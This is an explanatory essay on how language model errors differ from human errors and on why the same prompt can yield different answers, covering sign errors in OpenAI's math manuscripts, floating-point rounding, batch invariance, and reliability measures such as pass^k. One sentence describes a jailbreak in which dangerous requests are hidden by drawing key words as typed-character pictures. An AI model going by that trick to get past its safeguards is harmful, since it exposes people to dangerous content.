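Mathematics allows a closer comparison with human work because mathematicians can often identify the exact step that went wrong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on unsolved mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements.

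OpenAI treated the errors as normal. In 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, a spokesperson says the manuscripts improve through repeated correction, as other research manuscripts do. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OSVerify, a checking system by Liu's collaborators, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

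Mathematicians make sign errors too, and peer review doesn't catch everything, even at the *Annals*, one of the most respected journals in the field. The audits of the 50 *Annals* theorems found that seven of the papers omitted assumptions without which the theorem was false as stated, though most of these assumptions were trivial. We can't judge from these figures whether people or models make more errors. A missing assumption is a different fault from a wrong sign, and the *Annals* papers had passed peer review, whereas about half of OpenAI's manuscripts were unverified at release.

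An apparent sign error can also have an unexpected cause. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an objection that an earlier OpenAI proof had a condition the wrong way round. The manuscript gave the probability of failure, marked by a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed the formula to the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which wasn't in the proof. Anyone who saw only the objection might have blamed the reviewer's reasoning.

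Showing that a model has made a slip in Norman's and Reason's sense, a right plan carried out wrongly, therefore requires evidence of the right plan as well as a wrong sign. People sometimes include that evidence in what they write. Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a wrong answer as $t/(1-t)$ and then list it as 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where their formula gives 3. "Slip" is a reasonable word for this error because the correct formula appears in the same passage. For the withdrawn manuscripts, comparable evidence might be a correct sign earlier in the model's reasoning, followed by a wrong one in the written proof.

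Further evidence is that the model usually gets the same task right. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, using only results that came earlier in the book. Experts checked the suspected errors and found that 26 of the 1,395 proofs were wrong. The model proved every proposition correctly in at least one run, and when the researchers had it retry the ones it had got wrong under the same constraints, it eventually proved them all. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made no errors in one run each, though only an AI judge checked those proofs.

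The researchers call the errors "incidental rather than systematic", but they weren't spread purely at random. Four propositions failed in two of the three runs. If every proposition had been equally likely to fail, the expected number would have been about 0.5. The propositions that failed also had longer proofs, averaging 755 words in the standard English edition, compared with 153 for those where the model cited exactly the same results as Euclid. People also make more slips in long calculations, so this pattern is compatible with calling the errors slips.

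Slips and unlucky draws could equally explain why errors are more common in long proofs, because a long proof gives the model more chances to pick a wrong token. With either kind of error, the next attempt will probably succeed. Calling the error a slip also requires evidence that the model had the correct step available when it wrote the wrong one, and repeating the task can't provide that.

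## The view that the errors are neither

Language model errors may need a category of their own, separate from both bad luck and human slips. Schneier and Sanders (2025) make the best-known case for this in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They call AI "a wholly different kind of mistake-maker", and think its mistakes stand out more for their weirdness than for their frequency or severity. They draw four contrasts with human mistakes.

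| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mistakes come at the edge of what someone knows | Mistakes fall more evenly across all subjects |
| Grouping | One mistake in calculus usually comes with others | Mistakes don't cluster around particular topics |
| Timing | Mistakes increase with fatigue and distraction | Mistakes come at seemingly random times |
| Confidence | People who get calculus wrong often admit that they don't know it | Models are as confident when wrong as when right |

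In their example, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. A company that uses a model for business advice has to make sure it won't "forget what money is".

All four contrasts are empirical claims, and the half about machines concerns the models of early 2025. Neither Schneier and Sanders nor a United Nations University post that repeats the claims gives measurements for them. "Random" here describes how the errors look to someone trying to predict them, which is separate from nondeterminism. A model that said on every run that cabbages eat goats would still fit the description.

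The practical worry is that people have designed their checks to catch human mistakes. Suppose a report contains 100 statements, ten of them on difficult points, and a reviewer has time to check ten. If a person wrote the report and made three mistakes, all on difficult points, the reviewer can find all three by checking those ten. If a model wrote it and the three mistakes are equally likely to be in any statement, the reviewer will find 0.3 of them on average. Looking for hesitant wording won't help if the model's wording is equally confident throughout.

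Schneier and Sanders's argument applies mainly to checks that depend on knowing where or when mistakes are likely. They give the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people get tired. Rotation would do nothing for a model. They also mention hospital staff who count the instruments after surgery, and those staff will notice a missing instrument no matter who lost it.

They suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. They also suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a person wouldn't put up with. Repeating the question helps only if the wrong answer changes from one version to the next.

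Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the models' odd behavior resembles human behavior. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes the results of opinion polls. Models tend to guess familiar place names, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. Other failures have no human parallel. For example, researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing key words as pictures made of typed characters, a trick that wouldn't fool a person.

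### Errors that only look random

An error can look random because the observer doesn't know what caused it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

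McCoy and colleagues had predicted errors of this type, although this one looks like one of Schneier and Sanders's weird mistakes. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better on tasks that are common there, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 did much better on many of these tasks, but it still did better when the answer was likely than when it was unlikely.

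McCoy and colleagues conclude that people should treat language models as "a distinct type of system" and not evaluate them as if they were human. So they agree with Schneier and Sanders that the models' errors are unlike human errors, but they give a reason to doubt that the models' errors are random.

More recent models also make absurd errors that have a regular cause. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommend walking because it is close. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 questions with a similar trap, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or to pay with a photograph of banknotes, and added figures that could prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models avoided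 it in less than 30%. Models failed more often when a question contained more irrelevant numbers.

These percentages don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model had already answered incorrectly. But they show that a model can "forget what money is" for a reason we can identify and test. Schneier and Sanders say that life experience helps us guess where people will go wrong. We have much less experience of language models, so part of the contrast between human and model errors may come from how much we know about each.

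### Whether a model can fail at something it was not built to do

McCoy and colleagues use the purpose of the training to predict errors, while the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz uses it to question what the errors are. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), in BBC Science Focus, cites a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of the leading chatbots' answers about the news contained significant errors. In the article, Véliz says that AI gets things wrong "because it wasn't designed to get it right". She expands on this in a podcast, *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), saying that a language model predicts a response that a person is likely to accept as a good one, and that this has nothing to do with the truth.

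*Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, extends the point about purpose to error. It argues that an image classifier can be wrong about an image, but a system trained to predict the next word can't be "wrong" as long as its text is plausible. On this view, a mistake is a failure to achieve an aim, and the model's aim is to produce plausible text. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is plausible, so a model that writes it has made no mistake.

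The premise about design is only partly true of current models. Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. In mathematics, for example, the model earns a reward when its answer is correct, so developers did design that part of the training to produce correct answers. Véliz's description fits better where the reward comes from people's approval, since people can approve of a false answer. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz also limits the criticism to language models "as they are currently designed", so a change in training could overturn it.

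Even if the premise were wholly true, "Sydney" would still be the wrong answer. Someone who tells the time by a lamp post's shadow may be an hour out. The time is then wrong, though it would be odd to say the lamp post had made a mistake, since nobody designed it as a clock. The argument from design therefore counts against the word "mistake", at least when it implies an aim, but not against "error" in Senders and Moray's looser sense.

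The argument also applies to right answers. If the model aims only at plausibility, it isn't trying to be right when it answers "Canberra." Véliz accepts this, and calls the output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without regard for the truth. But if the model's aim is the same in both cases, that aim can't by itself explain why the model gets one capital right and another wrong.

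### Different causes in computer code

In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) looks for the difference between human and model errors in their causes instead of their pattern or purpose. The paper covers only computer code, which people and models now write together, and contrasts "human-cognitive" with "artificial-stochastic" causes. Its framework is philosophical, not experimental, and compares the two along four dimensions.

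Semantic coherence concerns whether the code makes sense as a solution to the problem. A person may have misunderstood the problem, while a model may combine familiar fragments that don't belong together. Security robustness concerns weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, which a person might leave in through haste and a model might copy from insecure code in its training data. Epistemic limits concern the limits of the programmer's knowledge and whether the programmer, human or model, can recognise them. Control mechanisms, such as a person's care or a model's prompt and temperature, limit errors.

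"Stochastic" has two meanings in this framework. In the first three dimensions it refers to the statistical patterns a model has learned, and it refers to sampling only in the fourth. Suppose a model is writing C++, where the usual command for displaying text is `cout`, but it writes `print` because that command is so common in the Python code it learned from. At temperature zero it might do this every time. The cause is stochastic in the first sense, but the error is stable, so this view differs from the view that the errors are due to nondeterminism.

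A difference in cause doesn't always make a different kind of error. If a program reads one item too many from a list, it fails in the same way whether a tired programmer or a model wrote it, and the same test will reveal the fault. Millière and Rathkopf make a related point about success, using the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from the one people use. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general method can still add. By the same reasoning, an unfamiliar cause doesn't make a wrong sum a new kind of error.

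However, Reason also distinguishes slips from mistakes by their causes, and this is useful because the two have different remedies. Coding errors may also need different remedies, such as rest for a tired programmer or better training data for a model. Chacón Sartori's distinction is therefore more useful for preventing errors than for finding them.

The two causes may also be more alike than they sound, since in both examples a frequent pattern displaced the right one. Norman's driver turned towards home because that was the usual route, and the model wrote `print` because that was the usual command.

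### Exams written for people

A stronger argument for a separate category rests on what we can infer from errors. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can reveal the misunderstanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways.

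They define an interpretation $f$ of a concept as a rule that classifies every example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with $f^*$ as the correct one. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions that only someone with the correct interpretation can get entirely right:

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

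If models can have interpretations outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, a model could answer every question in $S$ correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The board exam that the FDA has considered for medical devices would have the same problem if its questions were designed around human misunderstandings.

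Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about whether something was an example about 27% of the time, which the paper reports as 55% because it uses a scale where guessing scores 100%.

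The experiment did not give people the same tasks. It relies on the assumption that anyone who can define a concept can also use it, which isn't always true. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite earlier work by Lupyan in which people could say how to tell odd numbers from even ones but often mistook 798 for an odd number. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. This bias may explain some of the apparent difference between people and models.

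Studdiford and Lupyan compared 142 people with 46 language models. In one question, someone turns on the stove while the soup is on the table. The soup gets colder, but people and models often said it gets warmer. People answered 71% of the questions correctly, and in both groups changing a single word could produce errors that looked unpredictable. The best models resembled people less. GPT-5.2 got 87% right, and its answers were less like people's than those of some less accurate models.

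### Similar errors in different places

Two systems can make different errors on the same task. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports a test of memory for lists of digits in which models often got the digits wrong in different ways from people, even on lists that both failed to recall.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each wrong answer, they had a language model make small edits to a program for the correct rule, and they kept any version that reproduced the answer exactly. They found such a version for about half of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the machine errors, depending on which model was tested and how long it could reason. In both groups, the recovered rules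 were usually too simple, and the most common fault was relying on the wrong feature, such as an object's position instead of its rarity.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69 overall, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the two model set-ups that were more accurate than people, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.63, which wasn't reliably better than guessing. The classifiers used simple counts of programming operations, so a finer description might separate the errors better. Half of the wrong answers also had no matching program.

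Different puzzles were nevertheless hard for people and for models. The correlation between their success rates on individual puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of model set-ups. A reviewer who checked only the puzzles that people find hard would therefore miss many of the models' errors, even though those errors might look familiar once found.

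## Why the same question can get different answers

A model can get different questions wrong from one run to the next, even if the user changes nothing. Random sampling is the best-known reason, but answers also vary because of rounding in the model's arithmetic, the other requests a server is handling, the hardware and number format, and changes the provider makes without telling users. If this variation caused the errors, a model whose output never varied should be more accurate. We can check this because engineers can now make output identical on every run.

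### Sampling

Sampling is the easiest cause to control. Fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable, and greedy decoding removes them, although many models no longer accept a temperature setting. OpenAI's reasoning models return an error if a request sets the temperature, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which language models took a graduate economics exam.

Setting the temperature to zero, where users can, doesn't stop the variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that answers from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B still varied at that setting. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how stable models' reasoning is, compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 and found no change in the variance between runs. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the scores must have changed between runs.

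### Rounding

Computers usually store the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the last two digits of 1253.4. This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

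In the first sum, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ gives $10^{20}$ after rounding, so the subtraction gives zero. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Both examples come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025. The post also adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer gave 102 different results.

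Language models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds much more coarsely than the 32-bit format FP32. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 takes the total just past the halfway point, so it rounds up to 1.0078125. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

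Rounding alone doesn't produce variation, though. A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way every time, so something else has to change the order.

### Other people's requests

A common explanation was that the chips cause the variation. Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. If a GPU added up the cores' results in the order they finished, that order would vary by chance. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short blog post about the Thinking Machines work, says he had believed it too.

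Thinking Machines Lab found that the order in which GPU cores finish mostly doesn't explain why the same question gets different answers. Some GPU operations do add numbers in that order, but generating text with a language model usually requires none of them. When the lab's test program repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

The order of addition depends on how a server divides the work. To save time, the server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. The small programs that do the calculations, called kernels, adapt to the size of the batch. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so a kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine the results, which adds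 the same numbers in a different order.

One demonstration in the post multiplies a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then with 2,047 other rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms ran to about a million. Repeating either calculation on the same set-up gives the same result each time.

A change in how busy the server is can therefore change an answer in five steps:

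1. More or fewer people send requests, so the size of the batch changes.
2. The kernels add the numbers in a different order.
3. Rounding shifts the scores of the tokens slightly.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the lead can pass from one to the other.
5. The model continues from the new token, and the texts diverge.

The server is deterministic in the sense that the same requests, grouped the same way, would get the same answers. But users see only their own request, so the answers seem to them to vary for no reason. Servers that use other kinds of chips have the same problem. The remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request gets bit-for-bit the same result regardless of which other requests the server processes with it.

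Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

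Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions don't contradict each other. The post counts different texts but doesn't check the rest of them for false claims, so the experiment is evidence about variation, not error. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

### How close the scores have to be

Rounding can change the result of greedy decoding only if it shifts the scores by more than the gap between the top two tokens. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, put this as an exact condition. Suppose token $A$ leads token $B$, and $\Delta z$ is the amount by which rounding changes a token's score. Then $B$ overtakes $A$ if

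$$\Delta z_B - \Delta z_A > z_A - z_B$$

One study compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same chip. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching formats typically changed a token's score by about 0.026, and therefore the gap between two tokens' scores by about 0.037. The model produced different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 maths problems. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 where the texts split. Where the texts agreed, the top token's score was typically about 5.9 higher than the second's.

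In the Canberra example, the scores differ by a whole point, so changes of this size wouldn't affect greedy decoding. Rounding could decide the answer if the scores were 2.00 and 1.99, or if it changed an earlier word, so that different text preceded the capital's name.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the same effect on probabilities. They asked four models multiple-choice exam questions and repeated each test 50 times with different questions in the rest of the batch. The scores varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax. With two possible tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes a probability $p$ by about

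$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.037$, a probability of 73% changes by about 0.7 percentage points, and one of 99% by about 0.04. At temperature 1, a user would hardly notice the probability of "Canberra" falling from 73% to 72.3%, because sampling already produces "Sydney" more than a quarter of the time. Sampling therefore usually affects a short answer far more than rounding does.

### Hardware and number formats

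The order of additions also depends on the type of chip and how many chips share the work. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated the experiment in BF16, FP16 and FP32, which store each number's digits in 7, 10 and 23 bits. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems.

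| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The first two models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, varied most. The figure of 9.2 is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points, compared with 0.2 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. In FP32 the spread almost disappeared, which is good evidence that rounding caused it.

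It is less clear which set-ups vary most. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. They used different models and measured variation differently. Yuan and colleagues compared fixed set-ups, while Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch.

Changing only the number format can change most of a model's answers. Across the six models that Du and colleagues tested, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in BF16 and FP16, although repeated runs within either format were identical. They point out that a service may run the same model in BF16 on one machine and FP16 on another, because of default settings or an operator's choice. Each machine would then give the same answer every time, but a user whose requests went to both would still see answers vary.

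### Why long reasoning magnifies small differences

Every extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Suppose rounding changes one token in 10,000. A 200-token answer would then have a 2% chance of at least one change, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would have a 63% chance. One early change can lead to an entirely different line of reasoning.

Reasoning also seems to contain more near-ties. Du and colleagues found them about 1.7 times as often in models trained to reason as in ordinary instruction-trained models of the same size. Many near-ties are between words that are both acceptable, but the choice may change how the rest of the solution develops. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in BF16, the length of the answer to a given problem had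 an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the 12 set-ups, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't write out long reasoning.

Different lines of reasoning can reach the same answer. The DeepSeek-Qwen model in BF16 produced at least two different texts for 99.6% of MATH500 problems, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. Some answers may have changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right, which the overall accuracy wouldn't show. Du and colleagues compared the results on each problem for code written by Qwen2.5-3B. The two formats gave identical text for only 26.2% of the problems, but for 97.6% the programs either both worked or both failed.

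### Changes by the provider

People who use a model over the internet usually can't see how the provider runs it. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, does not claim that its runs are exactly reproducible, because the batching and hardware were outside its control. A provider may also change the model itself. Fu and colleagues cite research on detecting when a provider has replaced a model with a cheaper or less precise version.

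The instructions that surround a question can also change. The standard prompt for Llama 3.1, which Yuan and colleagues print in full, includes a line for today's date. If a service fills in the real date, the model receives slightly different text each day, even when the user types the same question.

Changes to the model itself are harder to notice than the effects of sampling or batching, because ten requests within a minute will probably all go to the same version. To detect a change, a user would have to ask the same questions again weeks later. Replacing the model can also make the answers better or worse on average, so a change in accuracy over several months may have nothing to do with nondeterminism.

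### The cost of identical output

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's first version, 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model took 55 seconds instead of 26. A better kernel for one of the operations reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this version took about 34% longer than normal.

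The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. It suggested that this might be why people used deterministic output mainly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) measured a batch-invariant matrix multiplication that was 36 times slower than the ordinary one, but this is the worst case for one operation, not for a whole model.

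Engineers have since looked for ways to keep the fast kernels. *CoRun* pads batches to a standard shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and layout of the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server chooses between kernels according to the batch. Its system fixes the few values that affect this choice. In tests with two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

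Higher precision is another option, but FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues used 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before using it. Du and colleagues recalculated only the last step in FP32, and only when the top two tokens were nearly tied. This added less than 4% to the time and raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63% on one set of maths problems, but it stopped helping once batches reached eight requests.

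Software labelled deterministic doesn't always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two kernels. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four sometimes gave different scores. Batch size was one cause, but results can also change when a server processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses work stored from an earlier request. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, and they proved that it gives identical results under stated assumptions about the hardware and software. They state that their definition of determinism isn't a definition of correctness.

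One reason developers go to the trouble of making arithmetic identical is that rounding differences can spoil training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another may recompute their probabilities in order to adjust the model. If the two programs round differently, the adjustments are slightly wrong. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. It didn't collapse when the two programs gave identical results, or when the lab applied a statistical correction for the difference. Xin and colleagues report a similar collapse with standard software and none with theirs. So numerical differences can indirectly cause errors by producing a worse model. Making that model's outputs repeatable afterwards wouldn't repair it.

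### Does accuracy change when the output stops varying?

Yuan and colleagues report the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on six set-ups with one type of GPU. Accuracy varied from one set-up to another in BF16 but hardly at all in FP32. The following table shows averages of their figures. The LiveCodeBench tests consist of programming problems.

| Test | FP32, average | BF16, average | BF16, lowest to highest |
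|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 43.3% | 45.6% | 36.7% to 53.3% |
| MATH500 | 86.8% | 86.7% | 85.4% to 88.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 73.5% | 72.7% | 69.8% to 74.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 30.4% | 28.9% | 27.2% to 32.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 5.3% | 6.2% | 5.7% to 7.3% |

Removing most of the variation didn't make the model consistently more accurate. FP32 had the higher average on three tests and BF16 on two. The largest difference, on AIME'24, was less than one problem out of 30. These results cover one small model, and six set-ups are too few to rule out an effect of a point or two, but most of the errors clearly remained. In FP32, the model got 17 of the 30 AIME'24 problems wrong on all six set-ups.

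Making a server deterministic should make a model's errors repeatable without changing its average accuracy much. Suppose rounding decides whether a model gets each of 100 questions right, and each answer is right on 70% of runs. A deterministic server fixes one answer to each question. Unless its arithmetic happens to produce right answers more often, the model will now get about 70 questions right every time and about 30 wrong every time. The average is still about 70%, but asking again at temperature zero can no longer correct the errors.

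Individual answers can change a good deal while the average stays nearly the same. Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B 100 school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. It got 27 right in the BF16 number format and 28 in FP16, but these weren't all the same problems. Switching from BF16 to FP16 fixed only ten of its 73 errors and introduced nine new ones, while the other 63 problems stayed wrong. In Llama-3.2-3B, which got about 66% right, only two problems in 100 changed.

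Xin and colleagues found that server load alone changed the answers to 33 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems on the standard version of SGLang. Even if all of those changes had been from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen by only 2.5 percentage points.

Sampling shows much the same pattern. *Many Steps into One* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with three random seeds on 600 questions, each with four versions of the background information. Accuracy on each version differed by less than one percentage point between seeds. Two seeds gave different final answers 8.1% of the time, but one was right and the other wrong only 2.4% of the time, so most of the changes were probably from one wrong answer to another. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 requirements and got a success rate of about 96% each time, although the number of valid test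 cases varied for ten of them.

Switching from sampling to greedy decoding makes a model's answers more repeatable, but it also changes how the model chooses its words, which can lower accuracy. With greedy decoding in FP32, the DeepSeek-Qwen model got 43.3% on AIME'24 on all six set-ups. With sampling at temperature 0.7, it averaged about 54% over 64 runs per set-up. On MATH500, it got 86.8% with greedy decoding and 90.8% with sampling. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) also found that GPT-5.4 was worse at temperature zero than at its default setting when judging whether a revised program still behaved as before, though this was based on only one run at zero. In Grover's tests the choice mostly made no difference, so neither setting is better in general.

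In *ReasonBENCH*, better prompts and better software for extracting the final answer raised the average score but did not change the variance between runs.

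## How to measure reliability by asking repeatedly

Two systems can have the same average score even if one gets the same questions wrong every time and the other gets different questions wrong on each run. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask each system every question several times and record the results for each question. Much of the recent work on this concerns agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, such as looking up and changing a hotel booking.

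The basic quantity is $p$, the probability that a single run on a given question succeeds. On the capital question, the model that usually answers "Canberra" has a $p$ of 0.73 at temperature 1. The value depends on what the tester counts as success. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. They count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it has no support for an answer and declines to give one. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined would score this as a failure, which would lower $p$ for the same runs.

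Two measures describe what happens over $k$ independent attempts at the same question:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With one attempt, both equal $p$. With four attempts at the capital question, pass@4 is 0.995 and pass^4 is 0.28.

A third measure, outcome consistency, comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For $T$ tasks with success rates $p_1$ to $p_T$, it is

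$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The formula comes from the variance of a single result, $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. The score also has a simple relation to agreement between runs. Two runs of the same task either both succeed or both fail with probability

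$$p^2+(1-p)^2 = \frac{1+(2p-1)^2}{2}$$

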